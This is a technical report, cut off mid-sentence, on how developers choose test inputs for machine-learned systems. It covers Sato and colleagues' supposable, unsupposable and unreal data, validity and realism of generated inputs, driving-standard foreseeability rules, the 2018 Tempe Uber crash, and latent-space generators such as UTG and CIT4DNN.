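# Telling plausible, surprising and impossible test cases apart when testing AI systems

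## Three kinds of test data and why the lines between them are unclear

Software built by machine learning gets its behaviour from examples. A training program adjusts a model until it reproduces the right answers for a large collection of data, and developers then test the model on a part of the collection that they held back. "Developer" here means anyone who decides which inputs a system should face in testing, including outside testers. Many developers also use generated cases, which are test inputs made by a program rather than collected by a person. A generated case can go beyond anything in the collection, but it can also be nonsense. Because a failure on nonsense is little guide to how the system will perform in use, someone has to decide, case by case, what belongs in the test.

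The decision can be hard even for a very simple picture. In *Unsupposable Test-data Generation for Machine-learned Software*, Sato, Kuruma and Ogawa (2020) trained a program on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and had it generate 100 images. One looks like a zero with short lines like a rabbit's ears. They say that MNIST contains nothing similar, but they counted the image as one that a digit reader should handle because a person can recognise the number. That is reasonable, but someone else could see a doodle that would never appear on a form or envelope. That person would discard the image if the digit reader called it a six, whereas the researchers would report a bug.

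### Why existing data is not enough

Existing data means the examples a developer has already collected for training and testing. Testing on a held-out part of it is easy and checks that the model has done more than memorize its training examples. But the held-out part comes from the same sources as the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how this affects the scores of classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out test sets, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every malicious prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers held out entire datasets, so that nothing from the same source appeared in training, the score fell to 0.912.

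Rare situations are a separate problem, which would remain even if the future looked exactly like the past. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply an old statistical tool, the Good–Turing estimate, to this problem. If f₁ kinds appear exactly once in a sample of n observations, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not in the sample is roughly f₁ / n.

Suppose a developer sorts 2,000 recorded drives by the main situation in each, and 60 situations appear only once. The chance that the next drive shows a situation not yet recorded is then about 60 / 2,000, or 3%. This estimate works because each of those 60 drives shows a situation found in none of the other 1,999. A drive picked at random from the 2,000 is therefore new to the rest 3% of the time, and the next drive should be new about as often. A model that gets 99% right in familiar situations and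 60% right in unseen ones would still average 97.8%, so a summary that reports only the average would hide the weakness.

Pal and colleagues also use a stricter threshold, estimating how much of the world falls into categories with fewer than five examples. The estimate was about 95% for data from wrist-worn motion sensors and about the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. These figures depend heavily on how finely the data is divided, because finer categories leave fewer examples in each. One public set of motion recordings contained 14 states when the researchers sorted it by activity alone and 78 when they added sensor tilt and intensity of movement. The estimate also gives only the size of the gap and doesn't identify which cases are in it.

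Collecting more data narrows the gap slowly. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, yet the company still simulates situations "never directly observed by our fleet" (Waymo, 2026). Developers of language models face the same limit when they replay past conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) acknowledges that this method finds only the failures that occur in the replayed conversations, and that new tools or world events can change what users ask next.

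### The classification

Sato and colleagues sort all possible inputs into three kinds. Supposable data are inputs that the system must handle and that the developer can readily think of. The system must also handle unsupposable data, but the developer would not readily think of them. Unreal data are inputs that the system does not need to handle.

In their diagram, existing data is part of supposable data, since a developer can easily imagine more of what is already in the collection. Supposable and unsupposable data together make up everything worth testing. Unreal data is the rest, and for an image recogniser there is an enormous amount of it, because the program will accept any picture of the right size. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images, nearly all of them static.

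The diagram is a little too clean, because even existing data, usually treated as the safe core, contains items that some people would put in the unreal region. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) took the 300 images in the MNIST test set about which a classifier was least certain and picked 18 that could reasonably be read as more than one digit. Among the other 282, they found some they judged invalid because they had no true label.

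Sato and colleagues want as many unsupposable cases as possible, since supposable ones are easy to make. They count any case made by brightening an existing image or adding noise to it as supposable, because the developer chose the alteration. That reasoning seems hasty, because a developer can think of each alteration without thinking of every combination. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestifAI* that a lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur separately but fail when both are present. Four kinds of alteration at six strengths each give 1,296 combinations.

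### What a developer can think of

Whether an input is supposable depends on the person considering it. Waymo's generated scenes include encounters with an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and the company describes the exercise as simulating the "impossible". Yet in April 2024 a circus elephant named Viola broke through a fence in Butte, Montana, and crossed a busy four-lane street at lunchtime. One driver told reporters that she filmed it because nobody would have believed her, according to Newsday (2024). DW's *Elephant escapes German circus* describes videos that appear to show another elephant, Kenia, walking down a residential street and into a busy road in Germany.

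An engineer in California might never put an elephant on a list of road hazards, while a circus hand would put it near the top. Whether an input is supposable depends on what the person judging it knows. For this reason, Sato and colleagues call the cases they pick out only "candidates" for unsupposable data.

The line also moves as developers see new cases. Once a developer has seen the elephant scene, elephants are supposable, and so are escaped horses and probably ostriches. The test suite still tests what it tested before, but its cases no longer surprise that developer. A case is therefore "unsupposable" only relative to a named person or team at a given time.

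### What the system must handle

Whether test data is real or unreal depends on the world and on the system's job. Sato and colleagues illustrate this with brightness. If a model works where the light is strictly controlled (for example, with a camera above a factory conveyor), developers don't need to consider changes in light, and a darkened test image is unreal. If the model works outdoors day and night, the same darkened image is real and the developer should include it.

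"Unreal" therefore covers two kinds of input. Some cannot occur, such as a photograph of a sunlit street in which the shadows point towards the sun. Others can occur but are out of scope, like dusk for the factory camera. Discarding both as unreal may be a mistake, because out-of-scope inputs often turn up later, for example when a lamp fails or the company sells the same camera to a farm.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes SmartInside AI, a firm that uses images to find faults in power grids and other sites, with clients in several climates. Before the firm takes its software somewhere new, it alters its images to show the local snow, dust or frost. When it wins a contract in a new climate, weather that was out of scope becomes weather the software must handle. Makers of automated cars already specify the roads, weather and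 traffic in which they vouch for their cars, and call this the "operational design domain". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such a specification is part of any claim that an AI system performs well.

Even if everyone agrees that an image recogniser must handle pictures of things that exist, Sato and colleagues admit that it is difficult to define exactly which images those are. They hold that an airplane with a piece of wing missing is no longer an airplane, so a picture of one would be unreal. An accident investigator would disagree, and so might an airport that wants its cameras to detect damaged aircraft.

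Measurements do not define plausibility either. Arif and colleagues altered images in ways such as blurring, brightening and zooming, then scored them with a standard statistic for how far altered images differ from unaltered ones. A person could identify the object in some images but not in others with the same score, and sometimes the object was easier to identify in the image with the worse score. The researchers also judged one version of a picture acceptable and another unacceptable, although the total severity of the alterations was equal. They conclude that plausibility depends on the data set, the alterations and their strength, and the application.

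### A network has no input check

Ordinary software often checks whether its input is valid. A function that computes square roots, for example, can return an error if its input is negative. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, describe the usual structure, in which the program first checks the input and then runs either its main logic or its error handling. A programmer had to decide which inputs are valid, and anyone can read that decision in the code.

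An image classifier usually has no such step. It uses arithmetic to turn the pixels into one score for each label, converts the scores into numbers that sum to 1, and returns the label with the largest number. Suppose a classifier whose only labels are cat, dog and horse receives a photograph of a car and produces raw scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0. The usual conversion (raise e to each score, then divide by the total) gives 27% cat, 12% dog and 61% horse, so the classifier returns "horse". It has no output for "this is not an animal" unless the developer adds one.

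Low confidence is a poor substitute for the check. Of the MNIST images that Weiss and colleagues pulled out, some were ambiguous and some were invalid, but others were ordinary digits on which the classifier had done badly. Low confidence does not separate the inputs a developer should throw out from the failures they most need to see.

### Valid, realistic, in-distribution, label-preserving

The system will not reject unreal inputs, so the developer has to. Most tools for doing this check a proxy for whether an input is real. Papers use overlapping terms for these proxies, so it helps to define the terms.

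*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if a human expert in the field can recognise it as part of the task and confidently give it a label from the task's list. Dola and colleagues use *valid* for inputs that resemble the training data, and Weiss and colleagues complain that other writers count relevant edge cases as invalid. From here on, this report uses Riccio and Tonella's definition.

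An input is realistic if it looks like something that would arise in actual use. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity using the example of a digitally altered image of a dog, which people may still recognise as an animal although it looks extremely unrealistic. An input can also be realistic but impossible to label. SmartInside AI altered a power-grid photograph to show a Canadian winter and got a white-out, which can happen in real weather, but according to Ghobari and colleagues not even an expert could have spotted a fault in the picture.

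Invalid inputs can still occur in the real world. A camera in Canada will encounter white-outs, and a good system would report that it cannot see. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests models on such inputs. It uses 1,404 generated pairs of physics videos, in which one change, such as an object blocking the view, makes the outcome impossible to tell. Models got credit only if they answered when they could and declined when they could not. The best of 16 models that take both images and text scored 0.292. A developer who deletes every input without a confident label would miss this weakness.

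In-distribution means statistically similar to the training data. In Riccio and Tonella's study, one generator made pictures for testing a classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. The pictures' small details all resembled the training photographs, and automatic checks accepted them. People saw an incoherent patchwork showing no object, so the pictures were in-distribution but neither valid nor realistic. Conversely, people can easily read digits on a background that is not quite black, but these digits are out of distribution for MNIST, where every digit sits on pure black. Similarly, Weiss and colleagues describe an ultrasound scan that shows an implant. If the training data included few implants, the scan is out of distribution, but a doctor can still read it.

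Label preservation concerns only altered inputs. Many generators slightly change an image with a known answer and keep that answer as the label, on the assumption that it is still correct. Riccio and Tonella show a house number that began as a 5 but that people read as a 1 after it was altered. The altered image is still a good picture of a house number, and a classifier that reads it as a 1 is right, but an automatic test would record an error. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues show the same problem with handwritten digits in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024).

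An input can keep its original label only if it is valid, because an image that nobody can label has no label to keep. An altered picture of a dog keeps its label however odd it looks, as long as it still plainly shows a dog. If it is altered further until it passes for a bright green cat, the picture is still valid but has none of the other properties.

Researchers do not always separate recognisability from naturalness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, puts both under "input validity". In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), Weissl, Riccio and colleagues asked people separately whether the object was present in each image and how realistic the image looked. But they also suggest that a cartoon-like image with a recognisable object is arguably not a valid test input, which is stricter than the definition Riccio helped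 write four years earlier.

### Variational autoencoders

Much of the work on generating and checking test cases relies on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of means and spreads. Each pair defines a distribution, and the program draws one number at random from each. The resulting list of numbers is called the latent value. The decoder reconstructs an approximation of the original input from it.

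Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce both the reconstruction error (the difference between the input and its rebuilt copy) and a penalty that grows as the encoder's ranges move away from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty keeps the training data in a known region, where nearby latent values give similar images and values far from zero are rare.

A trained VAE can generate new images or test whether an existing image is in-distribution. To generate images, a developer picks latent values and runs only the decoder. Sato and colleagues use related procedures with deliberately rare values. To test an image, a developer runs it through the encoder and decoder and measures the reconstruction error. A large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, but a small one can mislead. According to Riccio and Tonella, a VAE trained on a collection as rich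 as ImageNet learns so many small visual features that it can reconstruct almost any picture, which is how the patchwork images passed this test.

VAEs also struggle to draw complicated scenes. When Maryam and colleagues compared generators, VAEs were good enough for MNIST. On ImageNet, however, diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, produced more valid images that fooled the classifier.

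## Writing down which inputs the system must handle

If one developer decides what belongs in a test suite, the suite can be no broader than that developer's experience. The usual remedy is to write down the conditions in which the system must work and how far each may vary. Different people can then check the same generated case against this list and reach the same answer. People who know things the developer doesn't, such as circus workers, can also see what the list is missing.

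Makers of automated cars have gone furthest in writing down which inputs their systems must handle, because regulators need something to check the vehicles against before approving them. Most of the examples below come from carmakers, but the steps would be much the same for a camera above a conveyor.

### From intended use to a range of numbers

Developers begin by stating what the system is for and where it will work. For a car, the conditions it will work in are called its operational design domain. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), a shared guideline for Japanese car makers, requires this domain to include lane layouts and speeds as well as roads and weather. The car must also be able to detect whether it is still within those conditions, which is a version of the input check that a neural network lacks.

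Next, developers list the factors that vary. Everyday words are often too vague for this. For example, rain both weakens sensor signals and reduces tyre grip, and a test has to set each effect separately. For traffic, the guideline combines the road layout with the actions of the automated car and the vehicles around it, which gives 58 feasible combinations. The association built this list by working out how a car's perception, decisions and control can each go wrong. It then uses traffic and accident records to look for gaps, because it doubts that a list based on records alone would cover future events.

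Each factor then needs a range. Some limits come from regulations. If the authorities close a road when visibility drops below 50 metres, for example, tests in fog can stop there. Other limits come from measured traffic. For a "cut-in", in which a vehicle in the next lane moves into the space ahead of the automated car, the association set the vehicle's maximum sideways speed at 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, a vehicle moves the width of a 3.5-metre lane in about two seconds.

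The association uses this number to work out when a good human driver would brake. It put 20 ordinary drivers in a simulator and had a car cut in front of them twice. They took about 0.8 seconds to recognise the danger the first time and about 0.4 seconds the second time, when they expected it. The guideline uses the faster time, so its model driver recognises the danger after the other car has moved 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 metres sideways beyond its normal wandering in the lane. Using the slower time would have doubled that distance and made the standard easier for an automated car to meet.

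Finally, developers specify which combinations of values the system must handle. Values that are each within range can be impossible together. A lorry that is barely rolling forward cannot also slide sideways at 3 metres per second, and under the guideline, testers leave such cases out. Other combinations are possible but very rare. In measured traffic, the gap between two cars is related to the difference in their speeds, so the association estimates how often each pairing of gap and speed difference occurs. Sideways speed is almost unrelated to either, so its probability can be multiplied by that of the pairing. If a pairing occurs in 1 in 100 cut-ins and a sideways speed in 1 in 50, all three occur together in about 1 in 5,000. The test includes combinations that are more common than a chosen threshold.

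### Known, foreseeable and preventable

The international standard ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for example because a camera cannot see well enough. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car is safe in them. Developers must deal with the known dangers and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. "Known" is close to what Sato and colleagues call supposable, and the search for unknown dangers is largely a search for unsupposable data.

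ISO 34502, published in 2022, instead asks whether an accident is "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable". The Japanese guideline does the same and sorts events into four groups:

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The car must avoid the accident | The car should limit the harm |
| **Not foreseeable** | Developers should record the event and learn from it | Insurance and similar measures cover the loss |

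The guideline tests cars only on events that are both foreseeable and preventable. An accident is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. The modelled driver starts to slow the car 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and can brake at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The choice of standard therefore affects what goes into a test suite. A developer following ISO 21448 has to search for surprising events, whereas the Japanese guideline leaves an unforeseeable event out of the evaluation until someone has recorded it. However, "foreseeable" covers more than "supposable". The guideline defines it as anything that people could normally anticipate from past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge. An event that one developer never thought of is still foreseeable if a search of the records would have turned it up, and this arguably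 includes even an escaped circus elephant.

### Foreseeability in law

The EU's AI Act applies the idea well beyond cars and includes users who ignore the instructions. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. For example, a company that sells a program for screening engineers' job applications should expect some employer to try it on warehouse staff. Those applications are realistic test inputs even if the manual rules out that use. The Act also takes the intended purpose partly from sales material, so a provider cannot advertise a use and then exclude it in the small print.

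UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human steering. It requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (quoted in Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023, *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*). This wording sets no threshold for how rare an event must be before it stops being foreseeable.

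Broader UN rules for driverless cars are close but not yet in force. A UN vehicle forum approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. But a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July describes the main regulation as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months, a period that ends in late January 2027.

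The new regulation requires a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel set of UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to keep monitoring cars after release. Manufacturers will probably do much of the work of setting and defending the limit.

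### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the limits Uber had set and what the software did in the last seconds before impact.

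Uber allowed testing by day or night on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. On the night of the crash, the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car approached at 45 mph, so the drive was within all these limits. But the limits covered only the car, the road and the weather, not what people on the road might do. The NTSB found that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

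The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a goal that depended on its type. It normally gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk no goal. It also discarded an object's past movement whenever the classification changed, so it could predict that such a person would cross only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

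| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
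| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator had been looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

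The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The design gap is therefore only part of the explanation, but it is the part a better test suite could have exposed.

Pedestrians were common on that road. Over 24 hours that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a stretch of about 500 feet with no sidewalk. A nearby concert probably raised the numbers, and some of those people may not have crossed the road. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, along with four signs telling people not to cross, which suggests the city expected some people to try. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times.

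Crash records would have been less helpful, because the ten-year history of that stretch listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. A developer who set limits from these records alone could have concluded there was no problem. This is a good reason to use several kinds of evidence when listing what can happen.

The crash also seems to have been preventable. The car had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that system on and the sensors working perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. A generated case of a person pushing a bicycle across the road between crosswalks would have been well within any sensible limit on what the system must handle.

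### How a cut-off leaves out real events

Uber's design left out something common, whereas limits based on measured traffic leave out real events because they are rare. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) proposes a method that shows this clearly.

They count how often a type of scenario occurs per hour of driving and fit a probability curve to the measured speeds, distances and so on. They then choose a range wide enough to keep the chance of meeting a case outside it in an hour of driving below a threshold. If a scenario occurs λ times an hour on average and a share q of cases falls outside the range, the chance of meeting at least one such case in an hour is 1 − e^(−λq), assuming cases arise independently. This is roughly λq when λq is small. With five cut-ins an hour and a threshold of 1%, q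 can be at most about 0.2%, so the range has to include about 99.8% of cut-ins.

De Gelder and Op den Camp tried the method on 63 hours of driving data with a threshold of 1% per hour. The resulting range includes cut-ins with a gap as small as 0.81 metres and cars approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 38.6 metres per second (139 km/h). It also includes vehicles ahead that brake at up to 5.47 metres per second squared.

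The braking limit could exclude a driver ahead who brakes as hard as possible. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites tests in which ordinary drivers making an emergency stop reached an average of 0.689 g, or about 6.8 metres per second squared. The comparison is rough, since the two studies may have measured braking differently.

A threshold of 1% per hour also means that a car meets a case outside the range about once every 100 hours. If a company runs 1,000 cars for ten hours a day, its fleet will meet about 100 such cases a day for each type of scenario. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that a much lower threshold might be better for large fleets. They used 1% because they had only 63 hours of data, in which an event that happens once in 100 hours would appear 0.63 times on average. A threshold of one in a million hours would require far more data, or heavy reliance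 on the shape of a curve where there are no measurements.

The cases beyond the cut-off also tend to be the most dangerous, such as the closest cut-ins and the hardest braking. Discarding them as impossible is a mistake, because they are only rare. If a cut-in at half a metre falls outside the range, the developer should record that it was left out because it is rare. Checking whether a simulated cut-in moves as real traffic does is a separate step. A cut-off also doesn't help a developer find events that are missing from the list of scenarios. For example, measuring how fast cars change lanes won't reveal that the list should include an elephant on the road.

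### Who decides what is foreseeable

Arguably, writing down the inputs only moves the judgement from one developer to a committee, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The Japanese guideline bases its threshold for foreseeable events on "considerations such as social acceptability", but does not define how rare an event must be to count as unforeseeable. All the committee members it lists work for vehicle manufacturers, and its advisers come from a car research institute. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave the right threshold to future research.

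Committees also decide what to leave out. The Japanese guideline does not test whether a car keeps its distance from a vehicle whose load looks likely to fall off. The association thinks manufacturers should compete on this kind of anticipation, and considers a uniform test inappropriate. But many human drivers would see the danger and drop back, so the fall is foreseeable in any ordinary sense.

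The sceptic is right that someone still has to judge, but a written limit lets other people see that judgement and challenge it. If the limit for sideways speed is 1.8 metres per second, anyone with footage of faster cut-ins can show that it is too low. The same guideline uses speeds of up to 3.0 metres per second in its simulation tests for UN approval. The lower figure describes what a model driver should expect, while the higher one sets the range of a test. A developer who used the lower figure as the limit for testing would miss the fastest cut-ins, but a reviewer could point to the exact line that was wrong.

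Written limits can also be improved, though not always quickly. The first edition of the Japanese guideline, in 2020, covered only highway traffic. The 2023 edition added ordinary roads, and scenarios with pedestrians followed in March 2026, eight years after the Tempe crash. But anyone who read the earlier editions could have noticed that pedestrians were missing. If Uber had written "does not handle people crossing away from crosswalks" in its list of limits, almost anyone who had walked around Tempe could have told the company that this limit was unacceptable.

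A written limit also makes it harder for a manufacturer to get around a failed test by quietly narrowing the conditions the system must handle. Under the Japanese guideline, a car on a highway should stay stable in crosswinds of up to 10 metres per second. If a car loses control at 5 metres per second, the manufacturer may exclude such winds from the car's operating conditions, but it has to declare this limit, so regulators and buyers can see that the car is unsuitable for breezy days.

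## Generating cases the developer did not think of

A written specification contains only what its writers thought of, so tests drawn from it will miss whatever they missed. To find more cases, a program can produce unfamiliar inputs and a person can pick out the plausible ones, since recognising a case is usually easier than imagining it. For example, many people can see that a zero with rabbit's ears is a zero, though few would think to invent one.

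### Why altering existing data is not enough

Developers often generate test cases by altering data they already have. For example, a program brightens a street photograph, runs the model on both versions, and reports a possible bug if the answers differ. Testers call this metamorphic testing. It saves work because nobody has to label the altered picture, but Sato and colleagues count the resulting test cases as supposable. They also count as supposable the pictures made by networks that replace one attribute with another, such as a clear road with a snowy one. The developer has to choose both attributes and collect pictures of each before training the network.

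Ordinary sampling from a VAE doesn't help much either, because most latent values drawn from its bell curve fall near zero, where the decoder produces outputs that resemble the training data.

Sato and colleagues at Hitachi instead sample from the low-probability tails of the distribution, a method they call unsupposable test-data generation (UTG).

### Drawing rare latent values

For records made of numbers, such as house sales, UTG draws each coordinate z of the latent value from a probability density f:

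f(z) = (1/A) × N(z; |μ|, σ) if z ≥ 0

f(z) = (1/A) × N(z; −|μ|, σ) if z < 0

Here N(z; m, σ) is the height at z of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ. The density has one hump on each side of zero. The developer uses μ to set how far out the humps are and σ to set how wide they are. The constant A makes the total area under f equal to 1:

A = 2 × (1/2 + ∫₀^|μ| N(x; |μ|, σ) dx)

The 1/2 is the area of the right-hand hump beyond its peak, and the integral is the area between zero and the peak. Doubling the sum adds the left-hand hump. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the integral is zero, A is 1 and f is the ordinary bell curve, so UTG samples from a normal distribution.

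No rule gives the best μ and σ. The developer tries a pair of values, looks at the generated batch and adjusts them until the batch seems to contain as many unsupposable cases as possible. Sato and colleagues did this with a public set of house sales and chose 5 for both.

These settings are extreme. The integral is about 0.341, so A is about 1.68. On average, a coordinate is 5 + 5 × 0.242 / 0.841, or about 6.4, standard deviations from the original curve's mean of zero. Here 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation from its mean, and 0.841 is the area on one side of that point. In ordinary sampling, the average distance is 0.8, and a coordinate would be at least 6.4 away about once in six billion draws. If training worked as intended, it gave the decoder almost no examples from this region, so the decoder's output may not make sense.

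### The version for images

VAEs tend to draw blurred pictures, so Sato and colleagues used a variant called a VQ-VAE for images. Its encoder turns a picture into a grid and fills each cell with an entry from a fixed list. A second network, PixelCNN, learns which entries tend to go together. To make a new picture, the program fills a grid one cell at a time. For each cell, PixelCNN gives every entry in the list a probability that depends on the cells already filled, and the program picks an entry at random using these probabilities. The decoder then turns the full grid into an image.

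Before each pick, UTG cuts any tile's probability above a threshold t down to t, then shares the excess equally among all the tiles. Suppose t is 0.6 and four tiles have probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01). The cut takes 0.30 from the first tile, and each tile then gets 0.075, so the new probabilities are (0.675, 0.135, 0.105, 0.085).

The first tile is still the most likely, but the rarest is now 8.5 times as likely as before. If every cell of a 7 × 7 grid had these probabilities, the average number of cells containing a tile other than the most likely one would rise from about 5 to about 16. UTG changes the probabilities only where PixelCNN gives one possible next tile a probability above 0.6.

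A developer could instead share the excess only among the tiles that were not cut, which would give (0.60, 0.16, 0.13, 0.11) in the example. Sato and colleagues tried several rules and kept the one that produced the most unsupposable digits, but they warn that other data may need a different rule. They also chose t = 0.6 by trial and error.

### What the experiments found

In the house-price experiment, each record had 14 attributes, such as bedroom count and living area. Sato and colleagues generated 100 records and checked by hand whether the original data contained anything similar and whether such a house could exist. They counted at least 32 as candidates for unsupposable data.

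One candidate has 6.75 bathrooms and 3.5 floors. American listings count a room without a full set of fittings as a fraction of a bathroom. The original data includes a house with 2.5 bathrooms and 3.5 floors and another with 8 bathrooms and 2.5 floors. The researchers argue that the generated house is realistic because it is better balanced than either. They defend another candidate, a house of about 5,800 square feet whose neighbours' plots average over ten acres, in the same way.

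This argument is better at showing that the houses are plausible than that they are unsupposable, because an estate agent who had to describe an unusual house could probably come up with something similar. It also compares only two attributes at a time, so a record can pass even if its other values make no sense. A few of the 32 records contain errors that a simple rule would catch.

Among the 100 digit images, the researchers accepted three candidates: the zero with rabbit's ears, a zero with a sharp point on its right side, and a six with a dot inside its loop and a bottom line that fades. They say other images in the batch may also qualify.

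The researchers adjusted the settings to produce as many such cases as possible, then made all these judgements themselves rather than asking independent developers. A stronger test would have developers list every odd input they can think of before they see the generated cases, then count how many of the plausible ones nobody had listed. The researchers also did not run a digit reader or a price predictor on the new data, so the experiments show that UTG can produce odd but plausible inputs, not that these inputs expose mistakes.

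The low yield for digits matters less if the developer mainly wants ideas. Looking through 100 small images takes only a few minutes, and someone who notices the dot inside the six can then add dots to other digits and test hundreds of them. Sato and colleagues recommend using the output this way.

### When there is nothing between familiar and unreal

UTG relies on Sato and colleagues' assumption that data moving away from the training examples changes from supposable to "unsupposable" and then to unreal. This seems to hold for digits. As they lower t from 1, the images change from ordinary digits to odd ones and then to shapes that are not digits. People are used to reading bad handwriting, so they can still recognize a digit that has lost part of its shape.

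The researchers expect the assumption to fail for living things and vehicles, which need all their parts. They think an aircraft that loses part of a wing goes straight from supposable to unreal. Even if that example is debatable, the worry is reasonable, because a network that gradually loses the features of a wing is more likely to draw a smear than a clean break. They planned to try UTG on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the paper reports no results for it.

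### Whether rare cases reveal more faults

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) measured how often rare latent values cause problems. Its generator also uses a VAE, but it limits how far a latent value can be from the centre. For MNIST, a latent value has nine coordinates and usually lies about 3 units from the centre. In the rarest region tested, values lie either about 6.0 to 6.8 units away or unusually close to the centre. With nine coordinates, Hitachi's house-price settings would give a typical distance of about 23.

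CIT4DNN also spreads its cases out systematically by dividing the range of each coordinate into 20 intervals and covering every feasible combination of intervals for each set of three coordinates. Nine coordinates give up to 672,000 combinations, but about 15,000 images are enough because each image covers 84 of them. In the rarest region, random sampling had still missed 12% of the combinations after an hour and 1.5 billion samples, whereas CIT4DNN covered them all in 74 seconds.

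Dola and colleagues gave each generated image to two models trained for the same task and counted a fault when the models disagreed. For the two tasks in which the models output an angle, the two angles had to differ in direction and by more than a set margin.

| Data | Faults in the common region | Faults in the rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
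| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Airport runways (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare digits caused nearly four times as many disagreements between models as common digits did, but rarity made no difference for simulated driving. The digit result is hard to interpret because two models can also disagree about a scribble, and the researchers checked realism only in the common region. Some of the extra disagreements may therefore come from unrealistic images. The researchers expect that inputs too far from the centre will stop resembling the training data, but they leave finding that limit to future work.

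*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs rather than for a model's weaknesses, and so may miss those weaknesses. The driving result gives this some support. But testing is also useful for showing that a system handles a strange but plausible input correctly, which the developer would not learn from a search for failures.

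### Steering towards failures

Many generators look for weaknesses directly. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) describes SINVAD, which searches the latent space of a VAE instead of making small changes to existing images. Other generators look for a classifier's decision boundary, where it scores two labels about equally. Similarly, if a discount starts at age 65, testers of ordinary software try 64, 65 and 66.

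Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a generator called Mimicry that chooses which boundary to approach. It draws its images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. Suppose Mimicry draws a 5 and the classifier gives 70% to "5" and 20% to "6". Since 6 is the runner-up, Mimicry draws a 6 as well and blends the two latent values:

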